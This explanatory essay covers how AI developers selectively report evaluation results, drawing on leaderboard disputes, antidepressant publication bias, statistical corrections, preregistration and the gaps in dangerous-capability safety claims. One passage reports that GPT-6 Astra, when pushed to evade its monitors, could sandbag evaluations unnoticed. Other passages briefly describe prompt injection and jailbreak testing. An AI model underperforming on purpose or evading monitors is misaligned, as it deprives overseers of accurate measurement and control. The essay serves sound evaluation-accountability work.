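To see how much a developer could gain by choosing its best result, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

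LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It called the simulation arbitrary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the margins of error around 1,069 and 1,052 overlap, so the difference could be chance.

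That last point is correct but doesn't address the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance. The margins were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a typical random error of about 10 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of a model with errors of that size and published the best score, that score would be about 20 points too high on average. More votes would make the errors smaller, so the operators' figure of 11 points is also plausible. Both figures are well below the 100 points in the paper.

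A developer can also gain by finding a variant that really is better. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by the operators, argues that the simulation fails to distinguish this from luck, and that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good defence if the developer releases the variant that won, because new votes will remove the luck from its score and users will get the better model.

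But new votes won't show whether a developer has tuned a model to please the site's voters at the expense of other abilities. Private testing also gives developers more of the voters' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators replied that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard.

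A high score may belong to a different model from the one people can download, as happened with Llama 4. The operators of the LMArena leaderboard said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They promised to add the downloadable version and tighten their rules.

The leaderboard's rules now deal with some of these problems. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score from private testing is "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes. If a company wants a score listed before a model's full release, it must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the score if they turn out to differ. The later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules, but it also still lets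 developers test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw a variant. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. The policy includes neither requirement, so readers still can't tell how many variants a developer tried before getting a published score.

The Arena leaderboard began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October it was worth $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*. Arena earns money from companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, but it also has a reason to protect its reputation for neutrality. It now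 also ranks models on their behaviour, including whether they take actions nobody asked for or falsely say they have finished a task. If developers can test private variants for that ranking too, good scores on it will raise the same doubts as good popularity scores.

### Choosing the benchmark, the rival and the prompt

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report, even if it hides no version of its model. Chan (2024), in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, collected examples from leading companies' announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported results on only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 on the other four.

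Anthropic had made Claude 3 Opus look better by comparing it with the scores OpenAI had published a year earlier for the original GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find scores for both. The name "GPT-4" covered several models of different strength, and outsiders had trouble telling which one a comparison referred to.

The prompt can also affect a model's score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a broad test of academic knowledge, but it had told GPT-4o to reason step by step and compared the result with scores from models that hadn't received this instruction. Without the instruction, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's prompting method in a caption but didn't make clear that the other models had been prompted differently.

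Chan's most serious example is OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon, such as obtaining materials and growing the agent. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate questions and applied a stricter statistical standard to each, as researchers often do to avoid false alarms. GPT-4 made no significant difference by that standard. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that adding them together shows a significant effect. OpenAI may have chosen its method honestly, but that choice determined whether the headline result was reassuring.

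Chan still considers announcements informative. Large differences between models usually mean something, and the specific claims are almost always correct, but the general impression they create can be misleading. Readers can often correct it by checking which benchmarks, rivals and methods the developer used, if the developer reports them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that such details were often missing. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of cases. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

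### Every report has to leave something out

Developers can fairly object that they have to select, because they run far more tests than anyone would read about, and describing every one in a card would bury the important results. Leaving tests out does little harm if the choice doesn't depend on the results. Suppose a developer announces which six tests it will report, then runs those six and four others. If the model passes the six, the evidence still favours "safe" by 11 to 1, even though readers never see the other four results. The same is true if an outsider picks the six at random after the developer has run all ten.

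Scientists call this kind of advance commitment preregistration, and Reuel and colleagues include it in their framework for reporting AI evaluations. To prevent the choices described above, a developer would have to specify the model version, tests, prompts, tools, number of attempts, comparison models and analysis method before seeing any results. It could still change the plan if a test broke or its staff discovered a new danger. Readers could then see which tests the developer had planned and which it added or dropped later, and ask why.

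Arena already applies a simple rule of this kind to publicly available models. Once it starts testing one, nobody can stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever it is. The developer can't choose whether the score is published, but it doesn't have to reveal anything else about the model.

A fixed rule can't make a bad test informative. If the developer picks six tests that safe and unsafe models pass equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 however many the model passes. A developer could also run the tests secretly, see which ones its model passes, and only then announce its plan. Letting outsiders choose the tests would reduce both problems, though they would need enough expertise to choose good ones.

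A developer that didn't choose in advance which results to report can still tell readers how many tests it ran. Farina and colleagues suggest requiring compressed summaries, like nutrition labels, when an audience has no time for all the evidence. On a card, "the model passed six of the ten tests we ran" is barely longer than "the model passed six tests", and it needn't reveal any prompts. In the example above, adding the total would turn weak evidence that the model is safe into strong evidence that it isn't.

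## What methods for publication bias can and cannot do

When a developer doesn't say how many tests it ran, outsiders may hope to estimate what is missing from its published results. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have tried for decades to do the same for journals. Their problem is publication bias, the distortion that arises when a study's result affects whether it gets published. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it the "file drawer problem" and described the worst case. If a treatment does nothing, about 5% of studies will still find a statistically significant effect by chance. Journals might contain only these false alarms, while the other 95% of studies sit in file drawers.

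### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Researchers can rarely see the results of unpublished studies, but with antidepressants they could. A drug company must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to win approval for a drug. It must state in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data, and hand over the raw data afterwards. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what had appeared in medical journals. When they couldn't find an article about a trial, they contacted the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline.

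| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | In journals as positive | In journals as not positive | Not in journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA thought that 51% of the trials it reviewed did. The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

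Missing trials explain only part of this. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached journals had an average effect of 0.37, and those that didn't had an average of 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles described the remaining trials raised it to 0.41. In 11 cases the drug had failed on the main outcome the company had chosen in advance, and the article presented a different, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the 11 articles didn't mention the failed outcome.

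The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, so a reader who dismissed the whole literature as biased would have been wrong too. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had turned them down. Developers publish system cards themselves, so there is less doubt about who chose to leave results out.

### Looking for gaps in the published record

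Most researchers have no FDA file to consult and must work from the published studies alone. Rosenthal's own method was the fail-safe number: how many hidden studies, with an average effect of zero, would it take to make a significant finding disappear? Each study has a z-score, which is its estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). For n published studies, the fail-safe number is:

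(sum of the z-scores)² / 2.71 − n

Six studies, each with a z-score of 2, give 144 / 2.71 − 6, or about 47. Researchers may seem unlikely to have hidden 47 studies, so the finding looks solid.

But the hidden studies' results need not average zero. Suppose the treatment does nothing and journals print only the most favourable 5% of results. The other 95% then have an average z-score of about −0.11, and 26 of them are enough to overturn the finding. With six published studies, there would normally be about 114 hidden ones. Readers who relied on the fail-safe number would therefore have had false confidence in the treatment.

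Methods that correct an average for publication bias are poorly suited to dangerous capability evaluations, however well they correct it, because a single hidden result can disprove a safety claim. If a model gave useful help with a weapon in one test, a hundred tests in which it gave none don't cancel that out.

A funnel plot graphs each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If researchers have hidden small studies with disappointing results, one corner of the funnel is empty. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and journals print only results with a z-score above 1.96. Large studies with a standard error of 0.05 nearly all appear, and they average 0.20. Small studies with a standard error of 0.2 appear only if they overestimate the effect, and the published ones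 average 0.50.

Egger's test, from 1997, measures how lopsided the funnel is. The researcher plots each study's z-score against its precision (1 divided by the standard error) and fits a straight line. Without selection, the line should pass through zero, apart from chance. Trim and fill, which Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie published in 2000, corrects the average. The researcher removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side until the funnel is symmetrical, finds its centre, puts the studies back, and adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side.

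These methods work only if small and large studies would show the same effect on average if all of them were published. AI tests often break this condition. A developer might give its model 500 multiple-choice questions about biology and 10 hacking tasks that each take a day. Long tasks are harder and more expensive to produce, so the smaller test may also have the lower score. The plot would then be lopsided even though the developer hid nothing, and trim and fill would add results from tests that never took place.

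The methods can also miss real gaps. The unpublished antidepressant trials had a median of 146 patients and the published ones 153, so someone looking for missing small trials might have noticed nothing. Turner and colleagues wrote that no statistical test was known to reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

All these methods need standard errors, which system cards often omit. Readers can sometimes calculate them. For example, if a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. But this covers only luck in the choice of tasks, not how much the score would have changed with better prompts or tools, which may well matter more.

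### When the welcome result is no effect

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In p-curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn and colleagues introduced in 2014, researchers look only at how the significant p-values are spread. If there is no real effect, they should be spread evenly, with a fifth below 0.01 and a fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, about 74% should be below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. Hidden insignificant results don't affect the analysis, but it does require that a result just under 0.05 is as likely to be published as one far below it.

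P-curve is hard to apply to AI because it was designed for fields where people want to find an effect. A drug company hopes its drug does something, but a developer testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons hopes to find no effect, so the reassuring result is a p-value above 0.05. OpenAI's early GPT-4 trial, for example, found no significant difference at any stage of the task. P-curve would discard such results, which are the ones outsiders want to check. Even when a developer does want a large effect, as with coding ability, it usually reports a score and no p-value.

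### Reweighting the published results

Selection models are more flexible because researchers can choose a publication rule that favours any kind of result. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, begin with all the studies that researchers carried out. A study with result x gets published with probability p(x). For a given true effect, the share of published studies with result x is therefore proportional to:

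(how often studies produce x) × p(x)

To recover the original mixture of results, a reader gives each published result x a weight of 1/p(x), where p(x) is the probability that x is published. If journals publish significant results k times as often as insignificant ones, each published insignificant result should count k times.

Suppose k is 10, as in Andrews and Kasy's main example, and journals have published 100 studies. Eighty are significant, with an average effect of 0.5, and 20 are not, with an average of 0.1. The simple average is 0.42. The 20 insignificant studies stand in for 200, so the corrected average is:

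(80 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.1) / (80 + 200) = 0.21

The share of studies with significant results falls from 80% to 29%.

Finding k is harder. The more convincing way is to repeat the studies with the same methods and publish the repeats whatever they show. Before selection, a significant original with an insignificant repeat is just as likely as the reverse. If 50 of the published pairs are of the first kind and 5 are of the second, journals must have favoured significant originals by 10 to 1. If nobody has repeated the studies, researchers can compare the results of small and large ones. This relies on the same assumption as the funnel plot, that a study's size is unrelated to the effect it is measuring.

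Andrews and Kasy tried both methods on 18 economics experiments that another team had repeated. The first method gave a k of more than 30, and the second gave about 26. After correction, 12 of the 18 results were compatible with no effect, compared with two before. Andrews and Kasy also estimated a k of over 30 for a set of psychology experiments. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to appear as those that found no significant effect. Among studies of whether deworming increases children's weight, insignificant results seemed more likely to be included, but the data were too noisy to be sure.

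The team that repeated the economics experiments picked the most important significant finding from each paper, so the estimate of 30 reflects the team's choices as well as the journals'. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data would fit a k as low as about 12. A failed repeat also does not show by itself that anyone selected results. If every study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, about half of the significant findings will fail to reappear even when journals publish everything.

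A selection model can't show how many results are missing, because it estimates only relative probabilities of publication. In the example above, journals might have published every significant study and 10% of the rest, leaving 180 studies unpublished. Or they might have published half of the significant studies and 5% of the rest, leaving 460 unpublished. The published record would be the same in both cases. If a developer never publishes a certain kind of result, readers have no results of that kind to reweight.

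### Too few tests from too few firms

Even the best of these methods needs many similar studies. Guides to meta-analysis, the statistical combination of studies, usually advise against testing a funnel plot with fewer than ten studies. Andrews and Kasy had 18 similar experiments and still got only a rough estimate of k. A reader of system cards might find three or four published results on help with biological weapons, from tests with different tasks, participants and definitions of success.

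The models also treat studies as independent and subject to the same publication rule, but a few companies produce most of the important AI tests, and each has its own rule. Firm A, in the earlier example, published 70% of its good results and 10% of its bad ones, so good results were 7 times as likely to be published (k = 7). Firm B published 15% and 10%, so its k was 1.5. Suppose each ran 700 tests, of which 500 went well. Firm A would publish 350 good results and 20 bad ones, and firm B 75 and 20. A researcher who pooled the two firms would, at best, get a k of 4.25. Using that k to correct each firm's published results, the researcher would estimate that 80% of firm A's tests and 47% of firm B's had gone well, when the true figure for both is 71%.

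Repeating the tests would avoid some of these problems, but developers rarely give enough detail to do so. Reuel and colleagues looked at results that both a developer and an outside party reported. The outside parties gave the basic settings needed to repeat the test 16.6% of the time, and the developers never did.

For dangerous capability evaluations, then, the fail-safe number, trim and fill, and p-curve are the wrong tools, and nobody has the data to make Egger's test or a selection model work. Public leaderboards are more promising. Arena has many comparable scores with margins of error, and the votes a model collects after release effectively repeat its private test. If Arena kept both scores for every model, outsiders could check whether scores tend to fall after release, and by how much, though they still wouldn't learn how many variants each developer had tried.

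### Counting against a known list

Turner and colleagues found the missing trials without these statistical models. They had a list of 74 trials and checked which ones had been published. Outsiders can do the same for AI if they have a list of what a developer might have reported. The simplest such list is the AI models the developer has released.

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, from 2021 to September 15, 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story. Nine of those 31 had a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and for the remaining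 13 they apparently found some disclosure but no result they could match to the model.

This is strong evidence about what the companies publish. Someone deciding whether to use one of their new models could rarely have read a safety result for it on the day it was released. The evidence about what the companies test is very weak, since they may have tested privately. They could have tested anywhere from a few dozen releases to all 857.

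Some outside organizations also test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, after running a round in 2025. A company could take part without mentioning it in a model's documentation.

These developers publish so few safety results that outsiders can infer almost nothing about a particular model from a missing one, as in firm B's case.

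The count also does not show that Chinese developers are unusually secretive, because it covers only Chinese developers. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, only five of them Chinese. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no data from outside testing. Only four had their own system cards. The choice of list affects this last figure too, since an agent without a card may run on a model that has one.

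A list of releases can show only that a model has no published results. Outsiders need a list of tests to notice that a particular test is missing. They can assemble part of that list from the tests a developer promised in its safety framework and those it reported for earlier models. Only the developer has the full list, unless it has to register its tests in advance.

### Registering tests before running them

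The FDA's records of drug trials served as a register that let Turner and colleagues see when a trial was missing from the literature and when an article had replaced the planned outcome with a more favorable one. Someone could check an AI developer in the same way if it registered its evaluation plans. Suppose a developer registers a plan to report the share of hacking tasks that a model solves with its safeguards off, in the best of ten attempts, but its system card reports the share solved in a single attempt with the safeguards on. Both numbers may be accurate, but the second will usually be lower and so more reassuring. Readers could detect the switch by comparing the card with the plan, but would have no reason to suspect it from the card alone.

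Registration doesn't guarantee publication, though. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. This was still a great improvement on the older drugs, where journals had accurately reported only 3 of the 36 trials that the FDA didn't consider positive. Public registration of trials became far more common between the two periods and may have helped, but other changes may have too, including embarrassment over the first study.

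The FDA's system also depends on companies having to register their trials to get approval to sell a drug, whereas AI developers in the United States can release a model without anyone's approval. Even the FDA's register covers only the trials that a company plans to use in an application.

Evaluation Cards, a reporting system by Reuel and colleagues, shows how hard it is to cover unpublished tests. Their framework, which draws on 52 papers about good evaluation practice, includes preregistration, but the working system collects only results that are already public and leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. They explain that earlier reporting tools failed to catch on partly because they required too much work, and that requiring unpublished information would repeat the mistake. This is a sensible way to get people to use the cards, but it also means that if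 a developer runs a test and publishes nothing, no card will show that the result is missing.

Developers might object to a public register for the same reasons that they keep test prompts private. Sealed registration would address much of this objection. The developer writes its plan, adds some random text so that outsiders can't guess the file's contents, runs the file through a standard program that turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string and the date. Nobody can then work out the plan from the string. When the developer later shows the file to an auditor or the public, anyone who has it can run the same program, and the result won't match the published string if the developer has changed even a single word.

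A seal proves only that a document existed on a certain date. A developer could seal 20 plans and open only the one that suited its results, so the register would have to show how many plans each developer had sealed, and an auditor would have to see all of them. A developer could also run the test before sealing the plan. This might show up in computer logs, and outside evaluators can rule it out for their own tests if they get the model only after the sealing date.

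The other half of the remedy is a file-drawer report, a list, published with each model, of the tests the developer planned or ran but didn't report. An entry could be as short as "biological weapons trial, completed in May, result withheld for security reasons" or "persuasion test, cancelled before it began". Outsiders would learn which tests took place without seeing any results or prompts. Withholding a completed test's result would then look worse, as it did for firm A, but a developer that had run no test would no longer be suspected of hiding a result. Hiding a test would also become riskier, because omitting it from a list the developer calls complete would be a false statement, whereas leaving it out of a system card is only an omission.

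## What a safety claim can bear when test details are missing

Even with a full list of a developer's tests, readers would still have to judge how strong the evidence from each test is. A developer could say that a model gives no real help with biological weapons after months of expert testing or after an afternoon of multiple-choice questions, and readers couldn't tell which from the statement alone. Without those details, they need a way to describe the claim that doesn't go beyond what they know.

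### Four verdicts

Outsiders can reach one of four verdicts on a safety claim:

- Supported: the published evidence gives good reason to believe it.
- Unsupported: readers can see the evidence, and the claim doesn't follow from it.
- Uncheckable: readers can't see enough to tell whether the claim follows.
- False: the evidence contradicts it.

Missing details alone can make a claim unsupported or uncheckable, but they can't make it false.

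In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that point. Yet o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests reported, and scored so well on the fourth that OpenAI described it as "reaching saturation". *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman's June 2025 audit for AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI never explained how it got from these scores to its conclusion.

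Outsiders could not check Meta's safety claim about Llama 3.1. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company as saying, "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Meta offered little else, and the statement would be true even if the company had barely tested for uplift.

Details about how a test was run can give readers reason to doubt a safety claim, but showing that the claim is false takes evidence against it. OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on solving problems in virology experiments, and both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at this work. A careful reader could already have doubted this, because OpenAI disclosed that it had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. *What do model reports say about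 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that when SecureBio later tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, which showed that o3 was better.

### Conclusions that need no guess about motive

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to draw conclusions from incomplete data without guessing why the rest is missing. He calculates the answer twice, first assuming the missing data are as unfavourable as possible, then assuming they are as favourable as possible. The true answer must lie between these two bounds.

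Suppose a developer lists ten hazard areas, reports on six, and says that it cleared its model in all six. It may have cleared the model in none of the other four or in all of them, so it cleared between 60% and 100% of the areas. In general:

lowest share cleared = areas reported as cleared / all areas

highest share cleared = lowest share + areas not reported / all areas

The gap between the upper and lower bounds equals the share of results that is missing, here 40 percentage points. The gap is the same whether the developer was hiding bad results or ran out of time.

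Outsiders can still check some claims when data are missing. The developer reported clearing its model in six of ten areas, so the claim that it cleared the model in most areas is true even if it failed to do so in the other four. Outsiders can't check a claim that it cleared the model in all ten without those four results, though a failure in any of the six reported areas would have been enough to make that claim false.

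A reader can narrow the bounds by making stronger assumptions. If the developer had cleared its model in only four of the six reported areas, the bounds would be 40% and 80%. A reader who assumes that the unreported areas went no better than the reported ones could lower the upper bound to 60%, because the developer would then have cleared at most two of the four missing areas. But someone who rejects that assumption can also reject the 60% bound. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility, which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

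Bounds account for missing results but assume the reported ones are correct. If the developer's tests were too weak to find a problem, even the 60% may be too generous. Readers need details of the tests to judge that.

| Missing detail | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Number of trials | How often the model could fail without the test revealing it |
| Elicitation | Whether a low score reflects the model or weak testing |
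| Results with and without safeguards | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or just refuses to use it |
| Threshold for concern | Which scores would have changed the developer's conclusion |
| Human comparison | Whether a score is high or low in practical terms |
| Version tested | Whether the result applies to the model people can use |
| Testers' access and interests | Whether the testers could have found a problem and were free to report it |

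### No failures in how many trials?

A developer may report that its model never gave dangerous help during a test. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
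|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If the developer doesn't state the number, readers know only that there was at least one trial. The limit is then 95%, so they learn almost nothing from it. A "100% refusal rate" also means no failures, so readers need the number of trials there too.

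One failure in 100 trials is better evidence of safety than none in 10. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 5% in the first case and 26% in the second. A reader told only the number of failures would probably rank them the other way round.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a developer asks ten questions ten times each, readers may learn little more from the 100 answers than from ten, and the limit could be closer to 26% than to 3%.

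Having few test items also makes ordinary scores imprecise. Anthropic said in 2025 that it treated network hacking exercises as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. According to AI Lab Watch, Claude Opus 4 solved two of four such exercises. If those four were a random sample of similar exercises, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate would run from 7% to 93%. Readers can estimate this uncertainty because Anthropic reported the number of exercises.

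Even a very low failure rate can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress against one kind of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, someone making 100 of them would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new one. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI also ran a test in which the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and the model passes only if it withstands them all.

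### How hard did the testers try?

Poor elicitation can hide most of what a model can do. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of whether language models can find and exploit software flaws. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, reran some of the tests with tools meant to help the model work systematically, as a human security researcher does (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* reports that performance rose by up to 20 times and reached a perfect score on one group of tests. This is consistent with the rise from 5% to 100% that AI Lab Watch cites.

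The retest used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so it showed that Meta's method could miss hacking ability, but not that Meta's own model had it. AI Lab Watch agreed with Meta that its model wasn't dangerous, but thought Meta was wrong to believe its tests had ruled the danger out.

Who runs a test can affect the score more than which model is tested. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so differences in set-up may explain some of this, but it didn't explain what those differences were.

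A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task on one try in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent tries 65% of the time. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Counting several attempts is fairer when a user can easily pick out the best answer, for example by running code, while counting only one is fairer when a mistake would be harmful or hard to notice.

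These figures, from 2024 and 2025, show how large the effect of elicitation can be, but not how much today's developers underestimate their models.

A capability score is normally a lower limit, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more time. Developers accept this, and OpenAI's system card for o3 says that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". Missing details of elicitation therefore do little harm to a claim that a model *can* do something dangerous, since a success in the test shows the ability, but they can leave a claim that it *can't* with almost no support.

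A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. The company mostly saw evasion when it had told the model to do it, but the finding means that even careful efforts to draw out a model's abilities may not show the most it can do.

### When a score can be too high

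Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. The model may have memorised the answers in training, or it may use a pattern in the options to pick the right one. On questions with four options, a model that can answer 40% of them and guesses the rest will score 55% on average. An AI grader may accept wrong answers, and a developer may publish the highest score from several runs. Testers may also give a model help that a real attacker wouldn't have.

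Outsiders can sometimes check for these problems. In late 2026 SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both the virology test and a new version designed to make shortcuts harder. The model scored about 61% on each, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). If it had relied heavily on the old version's shortcuts, it should have scored lower on the new one.

Even an accurate score sets a lower limit on a model's ability only for the tasks in the test. Someone who can answer hard questions about laboratory work may be clumsy in a laboratory, and a model that answers them well may likewise give a novice little practical help. A high score on a knowledge test therefore weakens a claim that the model is harmless but does not prove that it is dangerous.

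Tests of behaviour don't give a lower limit in the same way. A model may behave better than usual if it recognises the test, or look worse than usual because developers choose hard cases. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its most challenging prompts don't represent average use. In a clarification added six days after it published the card, it also says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Readers who know how a developer chose its cases can at least tell whether the results are likely to look better or worse than the model's usual behaviour.

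### With safeguards, without them, and in which version

If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that can correctly answer 80% of the questions on a dangerous subject but refuses half of them will score 40%. Unless the developer discloses that scoring rule, the model will look less capable than it is. SecureBio avoids this problem by leaving refused questions out of its knowledge scores and measuring refusals separately.

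Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should always report test results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show how bad things could get if someone broke through the safeguards or stole the model, and results with them show what ordinary users and attackers can get now. In July 2025 the researchers found that OpenAI had published both kinds of results for o1, while Anthropic had published only results without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but didn't define the term.

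To show why both matter, they tested four models on chemistry questions too harmless to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
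| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying if we consider only what they know. If we consider only refusals, o1 looks similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but someone who stole o1 and removed its safeguards would have a more knowledgeable model than Gemini. The researchers couldn't access any of the models without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They call the exercise a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

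Safeguards can also change between a test and a release. In its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested whether an AI agent would help someone get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block them. With the biology classifiers off, the first version that SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of the requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. With the full safeguards on, every version refused every request.

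"GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests" and "GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request" are both accurate, but neither is much use to a reader who doesn't know which version was tested and with which safeguards. The first would wrongly alarm someone who thought it described the public product. A reader who saw only the result with full safeguards would not learn that one of the two layers had nearly failed before release.

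### Compared with what?

A score needs a threshold before it can support a conclusion about danger. AI Lab Watch found that developers seldom explained theirs. In 2025 OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its biology tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. It published detailed results for hacking but, according to the Future of Life Institute, had no formal threshold.

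When a developer doesn't state its threshold in advance, it can change the threshold after seeing the score. Anthropic said one set of biology tests was no longer valid for ruling out danger because Claude Sonnet 3.7 did too well on it. It later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same tests, without mentioning its earlier statement. Anthropic may have had a good reason for this, but it didn't give one.

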